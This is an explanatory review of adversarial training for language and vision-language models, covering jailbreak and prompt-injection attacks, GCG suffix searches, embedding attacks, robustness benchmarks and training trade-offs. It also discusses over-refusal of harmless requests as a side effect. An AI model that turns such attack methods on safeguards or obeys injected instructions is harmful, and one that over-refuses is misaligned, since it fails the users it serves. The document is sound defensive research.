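# Adversarial training of language and vision-language models: its effect on robustness and on fine-tuning

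## What adversarial training is and how it is applied to language models

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to attack. The developer searches for inputs that make the current model fail, trains the model on them, and repeats the search as the model changes. The method comes from image classification, where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used it against pixel changes too small for a person to notice (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). Researchers have since applied it to large language models (LLMs), which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and to vision-language models (VLMs), which read images as well as text.

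An image classifier fails by naming the wrong object, while a chat model can fail by helping with a request that its developer trained it to refuse, or by obeying an instruction that did not come from its user. Searching for failures and training against them therefore work differently for language models. It is an open question how much of the benefit of adversarial training carries over from image classifiers to language models, and how much helpfulness is lost.

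### Fine-tuning and refusal training

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change as each weight changes, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Fine-tuning applies this procedure to a model that has already been through its main training. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) describes it as starting from the existing weights and repeatedly updating them using the gradient, so that the desired response to each prompt in a smaller dataset becomes more probable. One can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, which shows an attacker how to change the input to raise the loss.

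Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the smaller dimension of $B$ and $A$) of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on ordinary language tasks, but they did not test resistance to attack. Much of the adversarial training work on LLMs uses LoRA to save memory, and its results may not carry over to training that updates all the weights.

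Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model which requests to decline. In refusal training, they collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and raise the probability of that refusal. They don't rewrite the requests during training to exploit the model's weaknesses, so refusal training is the natural baseline for adversarial training. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) compares an adversarial method with plain refusal training on the same refusal data, which separates the effect of the adversary from the effect of seeing more refusals.

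### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds that work, including role-play, social engineering, appended strings that look like gibberish, and very long inputs.

In a prompt injection attack, a third party targets an honest user by hiding instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, says the problem arises because current LLMs enforce no security boundary between instructions and data within a prompt. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 instances on 11,700 pages. Roughly 70% of the instances were in parts of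 the page that a browser does not display.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections also call for different responses. The model should refuse a jailbreak or offer something safe, but it should usually ignore an injected instruction and finish the user's task. Training a model only to refuse more often therefore doesn't solve prompt injection. The training objectives described below target jailbreaks.

### The min-max objective

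Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $L$ for the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The perturbation set $S$ contains the changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make. For images, the attacker may typically change each pixel value by at most a small amount $\epsilon$.

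The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at that point. If the worst allowed loss is small, the loss is small for every allowed change, and no attack within $S$ can succeed. This guarantee does not cover attacks outside $S$. It also assumes that the inner search finds the worst case, which no practical method can ensure for a neural network.

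The usual inner search for images is projected gradient descent (PGD). It goes as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point among the allowed versions of the input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move each coordinate by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. If the result lies outside the perturbation set, move it back to the nearest allowed point. This is the projection.
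5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and if the budget allows, start again elsewhere and keep the worst result.

The search increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because this is the same as decreasing the negative of the loss. The developer then uses the resulting input, with its original label, as an ordinary training example and updates the model's weights with the gradient. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly. This is evidence that gradient-based attackers will seldom do much better than PGD, though rare inputs with much higher loss could still exist that gradient-based search doesn't find.

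### A worked example

A linear classifier with weights $(2, -1)$ and no constant term gives the input $(1, 1)$ a score of $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 1 = 1$. The input's true label is $+1$, so the margin is also 1, and a positive margin means a correct answer. The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$, is 0.313.

Now suppose the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.4. The attacker lowers the first coordinate, whose weight is positive, and raises the second, whose weight is negative, which gives $(0.6, 1.4)$. The margin falls by $0.4 \times (2 + 1) = 1.2$, from 1 to $-0.2$, so the classifier now gives the wrong answer, and the loss is 0.798. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that this rule is exact for linear models, where the worst case lowers the margin by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights.

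PGD reaches the same point. Starting from the original input with a step size of 0.25, it moves first to $(0.75, 1.25)$ and then to $(0.5, 1.5)$. The second point lies outside the box, so the projection returns it to $(0.6, 1.4)$.

The outer update then takes one gradient step on the attacked input, with a step size of 0.5, which changes the weights to about $(2.16, -0.62)$. The worst-case margin rises from $-0.2$ to 0.44, and the worst-case loss falls to 0.498. An ordinary training step of the same size on the clean input would give weights of about $(2.13, -0.87)$ and a worst-case margin of only 0.07. The adversarial step shrinks the second weight more because the second coordinate of the attacked input is large and misleading, and this reduces how much an attack can lower the margin.

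Larger models have more coordinates, so the same movement per coordinate does more damage. With 1,000 coordinates and the same average weight as in the example, moving each one by 0.0008 would lower the margin by the same 1.2. The example also shows that random noise is a poor substitute for a search. If each of its coordinates moved up or down by 0.4 at random, only one combination in four would flip the answer, and in high dimensions the random movements mostly cancel out.

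### The objective for language models

For a jailbreak the same idea takes this form: find the rewording of a harmful request that makes the model most likely to comply, then change the weights so that compliance becomes less likely. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})}\, [h(x,y)]\Big]$$

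where $x$ is a harmful request, $\mathcal{A}(x)$ the set of prompts that the attacker can build from it, $y$ a response that the model $\pi_\theta$ generates, and $h$ equals 1 if the response complies and 0 if it does not.

A verdict on a finished text gives no direct gradient to follow, so developers usually work with the probabilities of prescribed answers. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced a loss with three terms for their method R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use a close variant, which, averaged over the data, amounts to minimising

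$$\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}} \;-\; \underbrace{\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

The toward loss raises the probability of a safe answer $y$, typically a stock refusal, when the harmful request $x$ is attacked. The away loss lowers the probability of the harmful answer $\hat{y}$ to the same attacked request. The utility loss uses an ordinary request $x_u$ and a good answer $y_u$, with no attack.

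Without the utility loss, the model can score well by refusing everything. Suppose it gives a stock refusal with probability 0.99 whatever the prompt. The toward loss is then $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01, and the harmful answer has almost no probability, so both safety terms are close to their best values. But the utility loss is high for this model, because all other answers to an ordinary request share the remaining 1% of probability. The loss on each one is therefore at least $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6. Xhonneux and colleagues report that Mazeika's group found the utility loss necessary for this reason.

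The two methods use different away losses. R2D2 minimises $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the harmful answer. This term flattens out once $p$ is small, so training stops pushing it lower. Xhonneux and colleagues minimise $\log p$, which falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so they add cut-offs to stop training from pushing $p$ down long after the harmful answer has become improbable. They also tried the R2D2 form in their own method and could not find a setting that left the model both robust and useful, which suggests that results depend on details of the loss that the general formula does not specify.

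Other methods protect ordinary behaviour by discouraging the new model from drifting far from the original. CAPO, a second method from Xhonneux and colleagues, drops the utility dataset and scores each answer against the probability that the original model gave it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues have the model answer benign prompts and penalise departures from the starting model along those answers, but they still report some over-refusal (refusal of harmless requests). A utility term penalises blanket refusal, but it directly guides the model only on requests like those in its data, which may not include harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

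### What changes from classifiers to language models

PGD changes an input in small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Tokens can't be changed this way because each one is a separate vocabulary entry. If an attacker may append 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{90}$ possible endings, and the gradient only roughly indicates which to try. Mazeika and colleagues used GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated attack that combines the gradient with trial and error. GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights, running on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Their training run called for eight attacks at each of 500 updates, which would have taken one processor about 55 days. They instead kept a pool of attacks and improved a few at each update, which reduced the whole run to 16 hours on eight processors. However,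 attacks improved for only a few steps are weaker than attacks run to the end.

The alternative is to attack continuous values inside the model, because PGD needs continuity. A model first turns each token into a vector, called its token embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues let the attacker shift each vector by a small distance, so PGD-style steps work almost as they do on pixels. Computing one such attack took them about 1/128 as much computation as an R2D2 attack. Other researchers perturb the model's hidden activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang and Birrell, 2026) still describes existing approaches as computationally demanding and hard to scale. Attackers using a chat window can enter text but not shifted embeddings, so experiments are needed to test whether robustness to embedding attacks carries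 over to written ones. Images are an exception, since an attacker who supplies a picture to a VLM controls its pixels directly.

A classifier's loss is computed from the probability of one correct label, such as "cat". A language model has no single correct reply to a harmful request. Safe and harmful replies can each take countless forms, but the training data usually include only one of each. This changes the training objective. In the original version, the attacker maximizes the same loss that the developer minimizes. In the language-model version, the attacker maximizes the probability of one particular harmful answer. The toward loss is then computed under that same attack, although a different attack might make the refusal even less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge this and leave using a separate attack for each term to future work. Strictly speaking, the procedure therefore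 no longer solves a min-max problem over a single loss, and it loses the simple guarantee that came with it.

Text generation adds another difficulty, because a model writes its response token by token and can go wrong after a good start. Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that training on a stock refusal directly corrects only the model's predictions of the words in that refusal. They prove that two models can have equal training loss even though one always returns to a refusal after a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's behaviour at different points in a text can vary independently, but real networks share weights across those points, so training at one affects the others. The proof therefore does not establish how a trained network will behave. In their tests, however, a model trained on stock refusals often went on to comply when its answer was forced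 to begin compliantly.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the unwanted output, so a person or a program must judge which outputs count. Mazeika and colleagues trained a separate model to make this judgement, and it matched human labels about 93% of the time.

The deepest difference is in the perturbation set. Researchers limited image attacks to small pixel changes because the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. With jailbreaks, as Rando and colleagues point out, the harmful output should never occur whatever the input, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write. They conclude that nobody can analyse or quantify the security of current LLM defences in a well-defined way, which is a strong claim, but its premise is hard to dispute. A developer must still choose some set to train against,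 and the guarantee of the min-max objective, already weak for language models, covers only that set. Low loss on appended strings, for example, implies nothing about paraphrase or a long role-play. Mazeika and colleagues make the related point that adversarial training makes a classifier's output steady under small changes, whereas in a chat model it is meant to rule out certain outputs altogether.

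### Two questions to keep apart

The basic evidence that adversarial training raises robustness is a fall in attack success rate. This evidence is stronger when the attacks differ from those used in training, or when the attacker designed them with knowledge of the defence. The baseline should be a model given ordinary refusal training on similar data, since any extra safety training may lower the rate somewhat.

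Researchers assess whether adversarial training harms a model's helpfulness by looking at its scores on knowledge and conversation tests and at how often it refuses harmless requests. These measures can disagree, because a model may keep its knowledge but decline to use it. A loss of helpfulness also has several possible causes. The safety and utility terms may push the weights in opposing directions, which researchers call gradient conflict, but a narrow utility dataset, an overly strong attack or a single stock refusal could produce the same drop in scores. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a fall in that rate means little without knowing how the same model responds to ordinary requests.

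## The record on image classifiers and early text models

Confidence in adversarial training comes mostly from results on image classifiers, especially on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". Researchers measure each classifier's clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures it labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack. The usual attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a limit written as 8/255.

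### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network against a seven-step PGD attack. It labelled 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same network trained normally. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network was correct on 45.8%. Normal training gives no protection at this perturbation size. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a normally trained classifier with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

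RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and one attack that uses no gradients. On 2 April 2026 the best entry had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained a very large network mostly on pictures made by an image generator. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, still ranks this entry first.

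This is unusually good evidence for a security claim. All entries are tested on the same perturbation set, so a model from 2017 can be compared with one from 2024. The claims have also held up under stronger attacks. The network from Mądry's group keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than two points below the original figure.

Most rival defences did much worse. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) lists five that made the gradient useless to an attacker. Better attacks cut their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 0% and 15%. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. One entry adds a component to Bartoldson's network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack lowers this to 73.10%, below the original network's score.

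The best model still fails on about a quarter of the pictures, and more computation is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves that predict robustness from network size and the amount and quality of the training data. The curves level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best model needed.

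Some of the remaining errors occur because the permitted perturbations can change what a picture appears to show. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model got wrong. Assuming they would have labelled all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team classed 727 of the pictures as invalid, meaning that the attack had hidden the labelled object or made it look like something else. Without these pictures, the best model's robust accuracy is 79.49%. The human judges were few and all belonged to the team, but the result suggests that a perturbation limit of 8/255 does not always preserve the correct label.

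### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean accuracy without giving the same network's score after normal training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 184 models from RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower than that of normally trained models with the same or a closely related architecture. The average gap was 8.52 points on ImageNet at 4/255 and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because no figure exists for the exact one. For the ten CIFAR-100 models with an exact match, the gap was 13.96 points.

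The cost grows with the attacker's allowance. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained one type of network on CIFAR-10 against attacks of different sizes and tested each model at the size used in its training:

| Attack size | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after normal training |
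|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 92.20% (clean) |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Adding clean pictures to the training data recovers part of the lost clean accuracy but reduces robustness. When half the training pictures were clean and half were attacked at 8/255, clean accuracy rose to 84.72% and robust accuracy fell to 37.56%.

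Tsipras and colleagues also constructed a distribution of data for which this trade-off is unavoidable. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The first feature is large and usually matches the label $y$, with probability $p$. Each of the others is a noisy number whose mean is shifted slightly towards the label, by $\eta$. One such feature is nearly useless, but many together are very informative. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, their average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time. If $p$ is 0.95, the first feature alone is right only 95% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the many weak features.

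Suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.06, which is $2\eta$. Moving each weak feature against the label changes their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which makes a classifier that relies on them wrong 99.87% of the time. A shift that small hardly changes the first feature, whose value is 1 or $-1$.

Any other classifier has the same problem. After the attack, 95% of examples have a correct first feature and weak features that point to the wrong class. They look the same as clean examples of the other class whose first feature is wrong, which make up 5% of clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can mislabel at most a fifth of that 5%, so it can correctly label at most a fifth of the attacked examples that look the same. By the theorem, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$. For $p = 0.95$, clean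 accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The proof covers only this distribution, where by design no classifier is both very accurate and robust. People seem to be both on photographs, although the results from Bartoldson's team suggest that they are less so than one might assume. The leaderboard is also evidence against the idea that robustness always requires a fixed loss of clean accuracy. The network from Bartoldson's team beat the one from Mądry's group by about 30 points in robust accuracy and 6.5 in clean accuracy. Larger networks and far more data improved both, though extra data might have helped a normally trained network as well.

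### TRADES and the choice of balance

Zhang and colleagues made the balance between the two goals an explicit setting. They split robust error into two parts: natural error, the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push them across. Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each:

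$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards the right answer on the clean picture. The second penalises any difference between the model's predictions for the clean and attacked pictures, and does not use the label. The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets how much the second term counts.

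The first increases in $\beta$ improved robustness the most. On a small network, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 added about 18 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 more points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, raising $\beta$ across the whole range lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

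The form of the loss function also affects accuracy and robustness. On a wide network with $\beta = 1$, TRADES reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The model from Mądry's group reached 87.30% and 47.04% in the same comparison. TRADES was better on both, so some of the earlier method's drop in clean accuracy was not necessary for robustness.

In the extreme case of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, a classifier can become stable by ignoring its input, much as a chat model can by refusing every request. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the labels alternate along a line in such short stretches that an attacker can always move a point into the other class. A classifier that makes no errors on unmodified points then gets every attacked point wrong, while one that always gives the same answer is right half the time with or without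 an attack. Mądry and colleagues observed this behavior in small networks trained against PGD, which ended up predicting one class for every image, although normal training could make them accurate.

### Robust overfitting and one-step collapse

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained image classifiers get much worse on new pictures when trained for a long time, while ordinary ones usually do not. Their CIFAR-10 model reached a robust test error of 43.2% shortly after the learning rate (the size of each weight update) was first cut at epoch 100, the 100th pass through the training data. By the end of training the error had risen to 51.4%, even though the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same pattern in another network, trained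 with a ten-step attack and tested with a 20-step one.

The remedy is to monitor robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keep the checkpoint where it is highest. This change accounts for much of the improvement that newer methods seemed to offer. On RobustBench, the model from Rice's group has a robust accuracy of 53.42%, slightly higher than the 53.08% of TRADES, but it uses a wider network.

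A second failure comes from training with a one-step attack to save computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step attack makes each training update take about nine times as much computation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the worst-case rule for linear models from Goodfellow's group, moving every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in one step. For small perturbations, a neural network is often close enough to linear for this to work. But when Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at larger perturbation sizes, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces, had no robustness to PGD, and did poorly on clean pictures.

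*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that adversarial training with a single gradient step can work if the step starts from a random point inside the perturbation set. The paper's small network has 43.21% robust accuracy on RobustBench, close to the 44.04% of the larger network from Mądry's group. The paper also found that single-step training can collapse without warning. Within a few epochs, robust accuracy against PGD drops to nearly zero, while the model still resists the one-step attack used in training. This happens because the loss surface becomes distorted, so that a single gradient step no longer finds the harmful perturbations, although a longer search still does.

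Some later one-step methods still collapse when the perturbations are large, while others do not. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested one that adds noise before its single step. At the smallest of four perturbation sizes on CIFAR-100, that method scored 22.68% under AutoAttack, compared with 23.78% for ten-step PGD training. At the largest size, it scored 0.00%, compared with 4.13% for PGD training. A version of AAER, the one-step method that the same work proposes to prevent the collapse, scored 3.46% at that size. A developer who looked only at the loss on the training attack could miss such a collapse.

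### Attacks outside the training set

The protection also extends little beyond the perturbations used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1, and its accuracy fell sharply when attacks slightly exceeded that limit.

Adversarial training can also make a model more vulnerable to a different kind of attack. In the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the robust classifier uses only the first feature. An attacker who may change a single feature by 2 can reverse that feature's sign and fool the classifier every time. The same change has almost no effect on the ordinary classifier, which averages 10,000 other features and gives the first one no weight.

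Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found a similar weakness in the digit classifier from Mądry's group. It resisted small changes to every pixel but was highly vulnerable to large changes in a few pixels. It was also vulnerable to attacks that limit the total size of the change, although Mądry and colleagues had tested it against such attacks with PGD and reported good resistance. A robustness figure therefore needs to come with the set of perturbations it covers, and testing only with the attack used in training can overstate robustness.

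### Gains on ordinary tests for text encoders

In 2019 and 2020, several groups fine-tuned language models with adversarial training and saw the models' ordinary test scores go up. The models were text encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which turn a passage into numbers that a small added layer uses to classify it. The groups attacked the models by slightly shifting the token embeddings.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) took several gradient steps to find each shift and trained on the gradients from all of them. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it raised the average score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) penalised changes in the prediction when the embeddings shift, much like the second term of TRADES, and limited how much each update could change the model. On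 GLUE, it outscored T5, which had 11 billion weights and was the largest model of its day. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. They reported that their method, ALUM, improved results on both ordinary tests and deliberately difficult ones, including for RoBERTa, which further standard pre-training did not improve.

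Tsipras and colleagues' work suggests how these results and the seemingly opposite image results can both be true. When they trained on few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added data, the benefit shrank and then became a loss.

Their analysis of linear classifiers offers a reason. An attacker who can move each feature by $\epsilon$ can cancel any feature whose correlation with the label is below about $\epsilon$, so a robust classifier ignores such features. In a small dataset, many of these weak correlations are accidental. A feature unrelated to the label will typically show a chance correlation of about one over the square root of the number of examples, which is 0.02 for 2,500 examples and 0.001 for a million. With a threshold of 0.02, adversarial training would therefore act as a regulariser on the small dataset, a constraint that keeps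 the model from fitting chance correlations, but on the large one it would mostly discard correlations that are real and useful.

Fine-tuning a text encoder is closer to the first case, because the model is large and some GLUE tasks have only a few thousand examples. The effect on accuracy also depends on the size of the perturbation. On the full MNIST dataset, clean accuracy went from 99.31% to 99.36% with training against a small attack, but fell to 97.37% with training against one three times as large. Researchers working on text encoders could choose perturbations small enough to help, whereas a security team has to defend against whatever changes an attacker can make, even if training against them lowers accuracy. Higher GLUE scores are therefore weak evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker.

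### What should carry over to generative models

The lesson about weak attacks is the most likely to carry over to generative models. They too can learn to resist a particular search procedure while remaining vulnerable to other harmful inputs. Attacks on text take a lot of compute, so developers tend to use short searches in training, as in R2D2. Tests should therefore use longer searches than training did, as well as different kinds of attack. The protection will probably be narrow for generative models too, which matters more for text because attackers have many more options than they do when limited to small changes to pixels.

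The trade-off curve from TRADES complicates comparisons between methods. A language model trained with more weight on the safety loss may just be further along the same curve, with more robustness and less helpfulness. To show that one method is better than another, a researcher needs to compare them at equal helpfulness or across several settings.

Whether robust overfitting will also occur in language models is harder to predict. It appeared in image classifiers after about a hundred passes through the data, while adversarial fine-tuning of a language model may last only a few hundred updates. However, sets of harmful requests are often small, so it makes sense to check robustness on requests outside the training data.

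The size of the accuracy loss in image classifiers does not reliably predict how much utility a chat model will lose. An image classifier has to be accurate and robust on the same pictures, whereas a chat model mostly receives its safety training on harmful requests and its utility training on ordinary ones. Safety and utility conflict most where harmless and harmful requests look alike, so adversarial training may cause over-refusal more than loss of knowledge. A chat model can also safely refuse any attack it recognises, an option a classifier does not have.

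Bartoldson and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think that if even CIFAR-10 has no strong defence, it may be impractical or impossible to make much larger models robust. This concern applies most directly to VLMs, because attackers can change the pixels of their input images, and image classifiers have failed to withstand the same kind of attack.

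## What theory says about adversarial training of transformers

The trade-off theorem from Tsipras and colleagues concerns a classifier with one fixed task. A language model takes its task from the prompt, which is also where an attacker writes. Theorists study this setting through in-context learning, in which a transformer (the type of network behind current LLMs) picks up a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Their theorems cover models far simpler than an LLM, so the conclusions may not hold for LLMs.

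### Regression inside a prompt

In the usual setting, a prompt contains $N$ solved examples and one query $x_q$. Each example pairs an input vector $x_i$ with a number $y_i = w^\top x_i$. The hidden vector $w$ is different for every prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples to answer the query.

The model is a linear transformer. An ordinary transformer scores how relevant each part of the prompt is and passes the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive shares that sum to one. A linear transformer omits the softmax. With a single layer, and a convenient choice of starting weights, its prediction is

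$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, x_i^\top A\, x_q$$

where training adjusts the matrix $A$. Each example contributes its label, weighted by how similar its input is to the query. Suppose the inputs are single numbers with an average square of 1, and $w$ is 3. The average of $y_i x_i$ is then 3, and with $A = 1$ the model answers 6 to the query 2, which is correct.

This model is easy to attack. In a prompt of 40 examples, adding 200 to the label of one example whose input is 1 moves the answer from 6 to 16. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves that, at every stage of ordinary training, an attacker can force a linear transformer to give any output by replacing a single example. The paper attributes this weakness to the model's inability to recognise and discard outliers.

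An attacker who writes text has less freedom, because each token must come from a fixed vocabulary. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) therefore let the attacker append $M$ extra examples and move each of their inputs by at most $\epsilon$, leaving the labels correct. These examples represent an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that an attacker adds to a harmful request.

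### Short suffixes in training, long suffixes in attacks

Searching for long suffixes is expensive, so it would help developers if training on short ones were enough. Fu and colleagues trained the linear model against suffixes of length $M_{\text{train}}$ and bounded its robust risk $R$ (half the squared error under the worst allowed attack, averaged over prompts) for suffixes of length $M_{\text{test}}$:

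$$R \;\le\; O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates in each input, and $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors. The result assumes that suffixes are not much longer than the original prompt and that $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, so the attacker can move an input by a distance comparable to its norm.

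Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths, and it stays the same if $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ does. If attackers use suffixes four times as long, the developer needs to train on suffixes only twice as long to keep the same bound. This rule doesn't give a number of tokens, so it does not imply, for example, that training on 11-token suffixes protects against 120-token ones.

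The square root comes from how training changes $A$. A longer training suffix adds a larger penalty, roughly proportional to $M_{\text{train}}^2$. Once this penalty dominates, $A$ shrinks in proportion to $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$, and the model becomes robust by responding less to all its examples, including the unperturbed ones. The squared error from an attack is proportional to $M_{\text{test}}^2 A^2$, and therefore to $M_{\text{test}}^2/M_{\text{train}}^4$.

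Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on unattacked prompts. For 40 examples with 20 independent coordinates of variance 1, and $\epsilon = \sqrt{20}$, the formula for the trained model implies that after ordinary training, the model's answers to unattacked prompts average 66% of the correct value. This falls to 16% after training on suffixes of length 5, and to 2% after training on suffixes of length 20.

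Fu and colleagues also tested the idea on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained each one with LoRA against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and then attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, using 100 harmful requests. When the test attack was also GCG, attack success rate rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20 tokens cut the success rate by at least 30% in every setting. On Vicuna-7B, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50 tokens.

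The correlation was less consistent with four other methods of finding suffixes. On Llama-3-8B, it was 0.26 for one method and zero for another, and neither was statistically significant. Two of the methods almost never succeeded after training, which left little variation to explain.

These experiments are good evidence that training on short suffixes gives much of the protection of training on long ones, at least against suffix attacks. They are weaker evidence for the square root, because many possible rules predict that attacks succeed more often with longer test suffixes and less often with longer training suffixes. A ratio without the square root might correlate with attack success just as well.

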